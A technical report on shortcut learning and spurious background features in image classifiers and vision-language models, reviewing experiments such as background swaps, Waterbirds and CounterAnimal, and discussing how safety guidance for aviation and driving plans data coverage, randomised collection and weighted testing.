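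For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the network learned the true rule later in training if exceptions were common enough. Some units continued to respond to the spurious feature. In the simplified calculation for a single unit, the true feature grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

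This is 0.28 if 5% of the examples are exceptions but 0.09 if 1% are, so in the second case the true feature takes roughly three times as long to catch up. A network might therefore be relying on the light only because training stopped too early, but we can't tell from this analysis how long a large network would need to train on real images.

More data can have a similar effect to more training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best rule minimises the total length of its own description and the corrections needed to recover the labels. Suppose the light predicts 95% of the labels and the shape 99%. The corrections take about 0.29 bits per example for the light and 0.08 for the shape. If the shape rule takes 10,000 bits more to describe, its total becomes shorter only after about 49,000 examples.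 If the light is always right, the shape rule's total never becomes shorter, which agrees with the information argument.

Kasetty and colleagues found that, on a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the order this theory predicts. The theory also predicts that more data can sometimes make the learner worse, by letting it pick up complex but unreliable clues from the surroundings. A larger dataset therefore helps only if it contains exceptions to the spurious pattern and the true feature predicts the label better than the spurious one.

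### Models that differ only in the field

Even with the same data and the same algorithm, a learner can use different features from one training run to the next. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave differently in the field.

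They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, varying only the final stage of training. The tests included distorted versions of the held-out images and ObjectNet, a separate collection of objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

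| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on held-out ones, and a copy's held-out score was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated images. However, the mean score fell by 56 points, far more than the differences between copies. Underspecification explains those differences, but not why all the copies did badly.

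D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in ten copies of a model trained to detect eye disease in retinal photographs. They tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more from one another on these images than on held-out ones, and the smaller number of test images did not account for the difference (p = 0.007). Camera type is an operating parameter, and the training data covered too few types to determine how the model would treat the new one.

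Training several copies and comparing them in unusual conditions is a useful check, but it can miss a shortcut that all the copies share. If the learner is biased strongly enough towards simple features, every copy will use the light, and they will agree on wrong answers in the field.

### Whether the description, the collection or the learner is at fault

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the rule that best fits the collected data is wrong in the field. The worked example with *p* = 0.95 is a structural failure. The pneumonia network's use of the hospital as a clue probably was too, since the hospital predicted the diagnosis so well. It makes little sense to blame the learner in these cases, because a learner that ignored the spurious feature would have scored lower on the developers' test.

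If the light and the label always agree in the training photographs, the learner's error is at most a matter of chance in which features its inductive bias favours. A bias towards shape might have avoided the error, but the coloured digits show that the same bias would cause errors in a task where colour was the right feature to use. The fault lies in how the photographs were collected, or in the description of the operating domain if it gave the photographers no reason to vary the light.

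The learner is more responsible for the error if the shape predicts the label perfectly and the data contain some exceptions to the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues note that in many perception tasks, the relevant part of the image is enough to determine the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues most directly that the learner is at fault. When the true feature is perfect, the best rule for the training data ignores the shortcut, but standard training favours large margins and can use the shortcut to increase them. In the paper's linear setting, a classifier that gives every example the same margin uses only the true feature. Training methods based on this idea also reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks, without shortcut labels.

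Other results suggest that changing the learner can help. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, was enough for a network to learn complex features on a difficult artificial test. But according to the paper, no general solution to simplicity bias is known, and it is still unclear whether this method scales to larger networks. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias may do harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, if some groups are more complex for the model than others.

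The data collection is also at fault, however. In the easy tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues, the failure disappears if the collectors remove the skews. Changing either the learner or the data would be enough. Collecting more exceptions also works when the shape is an imperfect clue, but someone has to know which conditions count as exceptions.

That knowledge should come from the description of the operating domain. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their training process enforces. The ODD can narrow this gap only for the parameters it lists. For the others, Lin and colleagues suggest keeping information such as the time and place of each recording as a partial safeguard. A training method can use this information to divide the data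 into batches, even if nobody thought of light as a parameter. They prove under what conditions this identifies the stable features. The safeguard would not have helped with the tanks, because if every tank was under cloud, no division by time or place could produce a batch in which the light did not match the label.

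## Controlled experiments on background and other scene conditions

The theory explains why a model might rely on the background, but not how much accuracy it loses by doing so. To measure this loss, experimenters change one condition of a scene and keep the object the same, or as similar as they can. Early experiments tested classifiers trained on a single collection of labelled photographs, and later ones test models trained on hundreds of millions of web images and their captions.

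### Comparing whole datasets

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of several research datasets a photograph came from. If every dataset had been a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier could only have guessed. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) reports that it achieved high accuracy, even though it was an older type of classifier that used hand-designed image features. Torralba and Efros also tested classifiers on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, and found the fall from 57% to 36% on cars. Like other outside tests, this comparison doesn't identify the cause of the fall, which could be background, viewpoint, image quality or even what each dataset counts as a car.

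Barbu and colleagues (2019) took more control with ObjectNet by telling people which background, object rotation and camera viewpoint to use when photographing everyday objects. A chair might lie on its side on a bed, for example. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues described earlier, ResNet-50 scored 50 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on its usual held-out images, and the larger BiT network scored 34 points lower. Those figures don't isolate the effect of background, because they combine all three conditions and an upturned chair may be hard to recognise in front of any background.

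### Swapping backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background by changing it while keeping the object the same. They grouped part of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They used an algorithm called GrabCut to separate each object from its surroundings, then placed it on a background from another image of the same class or from an image of a random class.

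They also removed the object from pictures by covering the rectangle around it with repeated strips of the background. They avoided using neural networks to fill the gap, because such a network might have learned to fill a gap on a flower with an insect.

The table gives the accuracy of two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and the other on only the nine broad classes. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 11%.

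| Test image | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The effect of the background is the difference between the second and third rows, which is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Comparing the first row with the third would give about 20 points for both, but much of that is damage from the cutting and pasting. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, the damage accounts for 14 of those points, more than twice the effect of the background. Few later experiments have a control as good as the second row.

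Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the network trained on all of ImageNet relied less on backgrounds. Using finer categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Increasing the training set from a quarter of the size of the basic nine-class collection to four times its size raised accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged. Training on objects with random backgrounds nearly closed the gap, but the resulting model was less accurate on the original photographs.

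In the same study, the researchers could find a background for 87.5% of the objects that made a model name the background's class instead of the object's. They searched for the worst background for each object, so a randomly chosen one would do much less harm. They also estimate that a model needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. This figure includes some errors caused by the cutting and pasting, because they counted every image that the model recognised in its original form but not when the object was on a random background.

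Other experimenters leave the object in place and alter its surroundings. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) adds random noise to the parts of an image that people had marked as spurious. For loggerhead turtles, this reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 97% to 23%, and that of a vision transformer, a newer type of network, from 77% to 46%. These results cover only one class, and as in the radar study, the networks may have reacted to the noise itself. To check for such reactions, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) puts each cut-out object on plain black, plain white and a random texture with the coarse-to-fine structure of natural images. If accuracy falls on only one of these, the replacement background itself is probably the cause.

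### Waterbirds

Xiao and colleagues changed the backgrounds of test images. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) also built a correlation between bird and background into the training images. They pasted birds onto pictures of land or water so that most waterbirds were on water and most landbirds on land. Bird type and background together define four groups. The two mismatched groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are small, so researchers use the dataset to study worst-group accuracy.

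The mismatched groups are harder even for some models that were never trained on Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and choosing the closest match.

| Kind of bird | On water | On land |
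|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Suppose that both kinds of bird are equally common and that 95% of each appear against their usual background. CLIP's average accuracy would then be 93%, and someone who saw only that number would not know that it misclassifies three in ten waterbirds on land. The gap must come from what CLIP learned from web data, because nobody had trained it on this artificial correlation.

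### The case that modern training makes the problem minor

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern argues that a modern network would be unlikely to become a brightness detector like the one in the story. He wrote about the convolutional networks of 2017, which scan an image for local patterns, but most of his points also apply to later models.

Before training, developers usually standardise the pixel values, which tends to remove differences in overall brightness. The random changes to training pictures mentioned earlier also make a rule based on brightness give inconsistent results for copies of the same tank picture. The design of convolutional networks also favours edges and shapes over averages across the whole image.

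Pretraining adds to this protection. A shortcut that identifies one category rarely works for others, so a network learning 1,000 categories from over a million pictures, taken by many people in many places, tends to replace such shortcuts with more general features as training continues. Developers with only a few hundred tank photographs would often keep the early layers of such a network fixed. Those layers already detect edges, and so few photographs could hardly retrain them to measure brightness instead.

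If a brightness detector emerged anyway, Gwern expects routine checks to reveal it. Its filters would look like random noise instead of lines and curves, and its heatmaps would not concentrate on the tank. He cites a 2017 demonstration in which hiding the treads in a picture of a tank disrupted a standard network's output, but hiding the sky did not. Military users would also want to know where the tank is. A model that had learned only overall brightness could not locate it, because one number for the whole picture contains no information about location.

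Gwern also cites studies in which networks lost only a little accuracy on new datasets, and the networks that did best on the old data usually did best on the new data. If that holds in general, better models will reduce the problem without anyone working on it specifically.

His argument combines three claims that could be true or false independently. A network can ignore brightness and still lose accuracy when a polar bear stands on grass, and a larger network can lose less accuracy than a smaller one but still lose some.

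### Crude cues

The case against a pure brightness detector is persuasive, but standardising the pixels does not always remove differences in brightness. Subtracting a picture's own average cancels a uniform change in brightness, as the Laplacian does. But many developers subtract a fixed average for the whole dataset, which leaves dark pictures darker than bright ones. Random changes in brightness are a better defence if they are larger than the difference in brightness between the two sets of photographs.

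An experiment by Liu and He tests the argument by repeating Torralba and Efros's experiment with large modern collections designed to be diverse. They trained a network on a million images from each of three collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. The network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. With other sets of three collections, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. As a control, they randomly split one collection into three false datasets, and accuracy on held-out images fell to chance.

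The network did not depend on crude cues. Liu and He applied one type of change at a time to all the training and test images, to destroy traces such as compression marks and characteristic colours. Accuracy was still 80.2% after strong random changes of colour, 78.1% after heavy blurring and 68.4% after shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels. This supports Gwern's view that modern networks learn something richer than average brightness.

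The defences he lists did not stop the network from learning to recognise the source, however. Random alterations during training made it better at this:

| Alterations during training | 10,000 images per collection | 1 million images per collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 76.8% |
| Random cropping | 66.1% | 84.2% |
| Cropping and random distortions | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Cropping, distortions and blending of images | 72.4% | 84.7% |

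The alterations make it harder to memorise single pictures, so the network has to find patterns that hold across a whole collection. This helps it learn the shape of a tank, but also any kind of scenery that appears only in the tank pictures.

Pretraining did not remove the information either. Liu and He froze a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a final layer to name each image's source, which it did correctly 76.2% of the time. So a frozen network can already contain the features needed for a shortcut, and training the final layer only has to select them, as in the husky classifier.

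Developers also cannot count on spotting the difference by eye. Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the task with unlimited access to labelled examples and averaged 45.4%. The 14 who had worked on computer vision did no better than the rest.

Liu and He trained their network to identify the source, however, whereas training a network to recognise objects does not reward this unless the source helps to predict the label. Differences between collections are not necessarily flaws either, since one may contain more products and another more landscapes. Liu and He say that the exact form of the bias remains largely unclear, and *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) set out to identify it.

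The test has become a common check on datasets. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists uses in driving, licence-plate recognition and emotion recognition, and on 15 public collections of brain scans. A high score would be a serious warning against taking scans of healthy brains from one collection and scans of diseased brains from another, as many developers of COVID-19 classifiers did with X-rays.

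### The cost of an unfamiliar background

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for backgrounds that mislead CLIP in real photographs. For each of many animals, they downloaded the latest 300 to 800 pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, and removed those in which the animal was unclear. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and had a CLIP model classify the pictures by choosing from 1,000 category names. They kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. They put each animal's photographs with the background where CLIP did best in an "easy" group and its photographs with the background where CLIP did worst in a "hard" group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal and 13,100 photographs.

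The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those against trees. Its accuracy over the whole dataset was 67.1% on easy photographs and 37.0% on hard ones. All 21 CLIP models in the main comparison were less accurate on the hard photographs, by 9 to 30 percentage points.

These figures overstate the usual drop in accuracy, because Wang and colleagues kept only the animals and backgrounds on which one CLIP model had done badly. They did this to find the spurious features that CLIP learns, but it makes their comparison with ordinary ImageNet classifiers hard to interpret. Those classifiers lost less accuracy, between 8 and 20 points, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of greater robustness to these features. A dataset built from the mistakes of an ImageNet classifier might well have favoured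 CLIP.

A more serious objection is that the photographs differ in more than their background. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded and may be half hidden by branches. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested the same photographs with a method meant to reduce the influence of backgrounds. For two strong CLIP models, gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed, so the background alone probably doesn't explain them.

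Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used a heatmap method to decide whether each of CLIP's mistakes came from the object or the background. The model they tested got 32.1% of the easy photographs wrong and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they attributed only 6.23% and 7.26% to the background. If these are shares of the errors, background mistakes affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, and so explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two error rates. In most of the other mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

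This analysis probably underestimates the effect of the background. Suppose a model classifies a photo of a polar bear on grass. It relies mainly on the bear, but "polar bear" and "brown bear" get similar scores, and the grass is enough to make "brown bear" the higher one. The heatmap would highlight the bear, and the method would classify the mistake as a confusion between similar animals, even though the model would have been right if the bear had stood on snow. Ruling this out would require changing the background but not the animal.

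Agarwal and colleagues did something close to this in the same paper. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach and a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy was an average of 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. Some categories barely changed, while others lost more than 50 points. But the image editor may also have altered the objects, and the comparison lacks a control like the one in *Noise or Signal*, where objects were pasted onto matching backgrounds and the processing alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 14 points. CLIP's true loss of accuracy therefore probably lies between the paper's two estimates, but neither narrows it down much.

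### Misleading features in questions about images

CLIP only matches pictures with text, but newer systems answer questions about an image in words. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 of these newer systems. The researchers looked for misleading features by starting from mistakes instead of guessing the features in advance.

1. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911.
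2. GPT-4o judged that a spurious feature could explain 1,717 of these mistakes, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, a person holding an umbrella might lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is shining.
3. For each case, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all of them.
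4. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models scored 30 points or more lower on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 questions.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
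| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The first column is biased against GPT-4o, since Yang and colleagues chose the questions because it had failed them. The scores of o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are more informative because these models weren't used to select the questions. They also did badly, so features that mislead one model often mislead others. But the ordinary questions may be easier for other reasons, so the misleading feature may not account for the whole gap between the last two columns.

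Only some of these features are backgrounds. In 37% of the cases, the error came from the most conspicuous thing in the picture, and in another 33% from things that usually appear together, such as ski poles and skiing. Some cases, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, hardly fit this report's definition of a spurious feature.

The selection also suggests that the problem is rare, since the reviewers confirmed 194 cases in 55,911 questions, or about one in 290. The real rate must be higher, because GPT-4o screened its own mistakes first and may have missed many. Still, a model can do very badly on these 124 questions and answer most ordinary ones correctly.

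Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference overall. Telling GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering raised its score on the generated pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%, but lowered its score on ordinary questions from 80.5% to 78.6%. The warning evidently helped GPT-4o make better use of the rest of the picture, but a warning that works for umbrellas and ski poles may not help with a cue that people can't see or describe.

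### The effect of scale

On CounterAnimal, larger CLIP models lose less accuracy between the easy photographs and the hard ones. The table below lists models in order of size, all trained on the same two billion captioned images. The last column shows the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones, calculated from the published accuracies.

| CLIP model | Easy photographs | Hard photographs | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
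|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

The drop in accuracy nearly halves from the smallest model to the largest, but the ratio of the error rates on hard and easy photographs does not improve. The largest model makes fewer mistakes on both kinds of photograph, but still makes almost twice as many on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion by comparing each model's accuracy on hard photographs with what one would expect from its accuracy on easy ones. Both descriptions are correct. A user who wants fewer wrong answers gains from the larger model, but an engineer who estimates the error rate from photographs with familiar backgrounds will still be wrong by about the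 same factor.

The five networks trained on all of ImageNet in *Noise or Signal* show a similar pattern, and Xiao and colleagues did not choose test images because the networks got them wrong. As accuracy on ImageNet rose from 67.9% to 80.0%, the accuracy lost to a random background fell from 13.6 to 7.8 points. The error rate on random backgrounds stayed 1.3 to 1.6 times the rate on matching backgrounds, with no clear trend. Likewise, BiT lost fewer points than ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, but its error rate rose by a factor of 3.5, compared with 3.1 for ResNet-50.

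Adding more data of the same kind helps less than using a larger model. When the training data for CLIP grew from 400 million images to two billion, the drop on CounterAnimal fell from 20.9 to 20.0 points for one model size and from 17.6 to 16.0 for another. A version of the second model trained on one billion images that were filtered more carefully lost only 9.4 points. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* similarly reports that its model, trained on 12 million images, was less sensitive to the backgrounds in Waterbirds than OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million.

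The accuracy a model loses on images without the usual spurious features depends partly on the category. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured this loss for each category in 89 models. Categories with large losses in one model tended to have large losses in others, with an average correlation of 0.69. Replacing a model with a larger one may therefore leave the same categories at risk, so anyone checking a system should test each category separately.

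The evidence on whether larger question-answering models do better is mixed. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger versions of CLIP, which many of these systems use to process images, are better at telling real members of a category from misleading look-alikes. But in SpuriVerse, the Llama model with 90 billion parameters did worse than the one with 11 billion on the misleading pictures, though better on ordinary questions. In the CounterAnimal study, MiniGPT4 scored 48% on the easy photographs and lost 8 points on the hard ones, while LLaVA scored 40% and lost 10 points. These losses are small in points, but they amount to 17% and 25% of the models' accuracy on the easy photographs, which was low even though the models chose from only 20 names.

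The newest models in these experiments are o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from the first half of 2025 and are several generations old by late 2026. Their successors may well make fewer of these mistakes. To test whether they also rely less on misleading features, experimenters would have to compare their error rates on pictures that differ only in such a feature, because the overall score could improve while the ratio between those error rates stayed the same.

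## Why guidance for safety-critical systems asks for coverage

Guidance for safety-critical systems recommends that the data cover the full range of operating conditions, so that a model cannot use any condition as a proxy for the label. Using a larger model does not solve the problem of conditions missing from the data.

### From a list of conditions to a collection plan

An engineer who follows this reasoning through would plan the data in four steps.

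1. List the operating parameters, such as light, weather and distance.
2. Give each parameter a range, taken from the requirements for the system.
3. Divide each range into levels. One choice of level for every parameter, such as "dusk, rain, 500 metres", is a cell.
4. Collect examples of every class in every cell, with the classes in the same proportions everywhere.

If *c* is the cell and *y* the label, the last step makes

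P(*y* | *c*) = P(*y*)

for every cell. Someone who knows only the cell can then guess the label no better than someone who knows nothing. The network may still use the light to interpret a shape, as people do, but a rule based on light alone no longer reduces the loss.

In the drone-detection data mentioned earlier, most targets approach along the camera's axis. Suppose the engineers divide the frame into nine regions and have 1,800 images, half of which show one drone. If 700 of the drones are in the central region and 25 are in each of the others, the centre contains a drone in 39% of the images and each outer region in only 1.4%. A network could then score well by reporting drones readily in the centre and hardly ever in the outer regions. With 100 drones in each region, the share is 5.6% everywhere, and position no longer helps the network predict where a drone is.

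Cropping can supply some of the missing images with little effort, because a smaller window cut from a large image can put a central drone in a corner. But a distant drone is still small after cropping. The engineers need new flights to get images of drones that are both close and near the edge, and they will notice that this combination is missing only if they listed distance as well as position.

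### What the plan assumes

The plan works only for the listed parameters. A collection that covered every cell could still contain clues such as the bubbles in the insect vials or the metal token on the X-rays.

To list the parameters of an operating domain, developers of self-driving cars usually begin with scenarios, which are descriptions of situations on the road. For aviation, Kaakai and colleagues propose a data-centric approach, in which engineers record the parameters along set dimensions and categorise the data that the component may receive. This makes it easier to check a dataset against the description, but someone still has to think of each parameter, and the assumption that none is missing is the hardest to check. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives only limited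 guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into a description of one component's domain.

The cells also have to be small enough. In Blay Whitby's version of the tank story, the morning and afternoon photographs all belong to the cell "day". That cell would contain as many pictures with tanks as without, but a network could still distinguish them by the angle of the shadows. Splitting the day into hours would expose the problem. Even then, a parameter that people describe in words may not match what a network measures, as the experiment with tinted cats and dogs showed.

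Finally, every class has to appear in every cell. Sampling each parameter evenly is not enough, as the table of indoor cats and outdoor dogs showed, and neither is comparing each parameter separately with the label. Suppose a team photographs tanks on summer days and winter nights, and empty forest on summer nights and winter days, with equal numbers of each. Half the tanks appear by day and half in summer, and the same is true of the empty scenes. Neither season nor time of day alone predicts the label, but together they determine it.

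Ashmore and colleagues describe several checks for such gaps. Plotting how often each value of a feature occurs would miss the problem with the summer and winter tanks, but a search for regions of the data that contain only one class would find it. Another method looks for large "empty hyper-rectangles", which are combinations of ranges with no examples. If an input falls in the middle of one during use, the system should detect that the model has no training data there. All these checks need a record of the season and time of day for each picture, or some other feature that captures them.

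### A million cells

Ten parameters with four levels each make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. With two classes, the team has to fill 2,097,152 combinations. Making the cells finer by doubling the levels per parameter raises their number to more than a billion.

Taking photographs at random is a poor way to fill the cells. If a team took 1,048,576 random photographs, as many as there are cells, and every cell was equally likely, about 37% of the cells would remain empty. Filling them all would take about 15 million photographs on average, and far more in reality, because some conditions are much rarer than others. Engineers can exclude impossible cells, such as bright sunshine at night, but each exclusion is another judgement that could be wrong.

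Simulated images are cheaper, but they add another parameter, which is whether an image is real or simulated. Ashmore and colleagues list as an open problem how to show that synthetic data reflect the operating domain and not a peculiarity of the simulator. If a team simulates mostly one class, a model can predict the label from the look of the simulated images, just as COVID-19 models could from the source of the X-rays.

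Software testers who face a similar number of combinations often use covering arrays, which are short lists of settings in which every pair of values, or every triple, occurs at least once. With ten parameters of four levels each, any two parameters have 16 combinations of levels. Each setting contains only one of those combinations, so a list that covers every pair needs at least 16 settings.

The following construction shows that 28 are enough.

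1. Start with the first five parameters. A standard arrangement called an orthogonal array has 16 settings in which every pair of values occurs exactly once.
2. Copy the values of parameters 1 to 5 to parameters 6 to 10. This covers all pairs except those between a parameter and its own copy, such as 1 and 6, which always have the same level.
3. Add 12 settings in which parameters 1 to 5 all have one level and parameters 6 to 10 all have another. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose two different levels in order, and together they supply the missing pairs.

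A similar construction for triples combines 64 settings with another 48.

| What the list has to contain | Number of settings needed |
|---|---|
| Every value of every parameter | 4 |
| Every pair of values | Between 16 and 28 |
| Every triple of values | Between 64 and 112 |
| Every cell | 1,048,576 |

How the team treats the class matters more than the length of the list. If they add it to the array as an eleventh parameter, each class appears at least once with every value of the other ten, but it may appear once with one value and ten times with another, so a strong correlation can remain. If they instead photograph every class equally often in each of the 28 settings, the conditions have the same distribution in every class. No combination of the ten parameters then predicts the label in the collected data, even though the team has sampled fewer than 0.003% of the cells.

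Breaking the link between conditions and label therefore takes far fewer settings than filling all the cells. But filling them also shows the model what a tank looks like in each set of conditions. A model trained on 28 settings has to extrapolate to more than a million others, some of which may be hard for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. Covering arrays suit software in which faults depend on two or three values at a time, but a neural network's error may depend on many conditions at once.

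### Randomised collection

Engineers can reduce bias from parameters they haven't listed by collecting data in random order. Thomas Dietterich reached this conclusion after his classifier identified insects by the bubbles in their photographs. If the next class to photograph is chosen at random, the day, the equipment and the photographer can't influence the choice, so any remaining correlation between them and the label is due to chance.

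The effect of luck depends on the number of independent draws, not the number of photographs. Suppose a team has ten days, five sunny and five cloudy, and randomly picks five of them for photographing tanks. There are 252 ways to pick the days. The weather matches the label perfectly in only two, or 0.8%, but a rule based on the weather is right for at least 80% of the photographs in 52, or 21%. Taking a thousand pictures a day would not change these odds. With 100 days, half of them sunny, the rule would typically be right for between 45% and 55% of the pictures.

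A better plan is to photograph both classes every day, in random order. Anything that stays the same throughout a day then occurs equally often with each class, whether or not anyone has listed it. Conditions that change within a day, such as passing clouds, can still differ between the classes by chance, but a large difference is less likely because there are many more photographs than days.

Randomisation cannot vary a condition that never changed. If the team used one camera at one site in one summer, shuffling the order adds no information about other cameras, sites or seasons. Randomisation also cannot remove clues that result from the class itself, such as the rulers that dermatologists place beside worrying moles.

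In many fields, nobody can assign the conditions. Researchers cannot, for example, randomly choose which hospital treats a patient with pneumonia. They can choose which existing images to use, as Zech and colleagues did to give both hospitals' images the same rate of disease, but this works only for a condition they know about and have recorded.

Coverage and randomisation therefore work best together. The list of parameters requires the team to go out at night and in the rain, which a random order alone would not. Randomising the order protects against some of the factors the list omits. For trials under controlled conditions, Ashmore and colleagues recommend a plan that justifies the choice of values and draws on established methods of experimental design.

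### Completeness and representativeness

Safety guidance often calls for data that are both complete and representative, but these aims can conflict. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* sets the objective that training data be "sufficiently representative" of the operating environment, and its explanation adds that they must cover all operating scenarios in the defined environment. If fog occurs on 1% of flights, a representative set of 1,000 images contains about ten with fog, which may be too few to learn from.

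Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, who wrote the practical guidance for this objective, ask for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They define completeness by the distributions and combinations of features in the data. Their example of an incomplete dataset, for which they cite the wolf-versus-husky paper, is one where the background is inappropriately correlated with the type of animal.

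This requirement is stricter than having some data for every part of the domain. The cat and dog data in the earlier table has no empty cells, but it would fail the York definition because the background still predicts the animal. The guidance sets no threshold for how strong a correlation must be to count as inappropriate, so the developer and whoever reviews the safety case have to decide.

Cappi and colleagues, whose dataset standard comes from a French research programme called DEEL, resolve the conflict by setting different requirements for training and test data. They recommend that test data contain each condition in the proportion expected in use, to estimate how well the system will perform in operation. Training data need not follow these proportions and may include many more examples of difficult, informative or critical situations, such as take-off and landing, as long as the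 data cover as much of the domain as possible. They also recommend sufficient data for every situation, which they define as a type of object together with the operating conditions, so each class would have to appear in each cell. They admit that it is difficult to say how many examples are sufficient.

Field proportions also have a drawback in testing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector's true accuracy depends on the weather as shown below, and its developers have only 1,000 test images. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, in percentage points, which measure how far each estimate is likely to be from the true value.

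| Weather | Share in use | True accuracy | Images in field proportions | Images with uniform coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 98% | 800 (0.5) | 250 (0.9) |
| Rain | 15% | 95% | 150 (1.8) | 250 (1.4) |
| Snow | 4% | 90% | 40 (4.7) | 250 (1.9) |
| Fog | 1% | 60% | 10 (15.5) | 250 (3.1) |

The detector's accuracy in use is 96.9%, and the test in field proportions estimates this directly. But that test would hardly show how bad the detector is in fog, since it could easily score 80% on the ten fog images. The uniform test would reveal the problem. Its simple average of 85.8% would be misleading, but the developers could correct it by weighting the accuracy in each type of weather by how often that weather occurs in use. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 for the test in field proportions, but this small loss of precision is worth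 accepting to learn how the detector performs in fog.

This correction works only for conditions that the developers listed and whose frequency they know. A random sample of images from actual operation contains raindrops on the lens about as often as they occur, even if nobody thought to list them. This advantage depends on the sample coming from operation. A team that fills quotas for sun, rain, snow and fog on one airfield gets the right proportions of weather but no information about other airfields.

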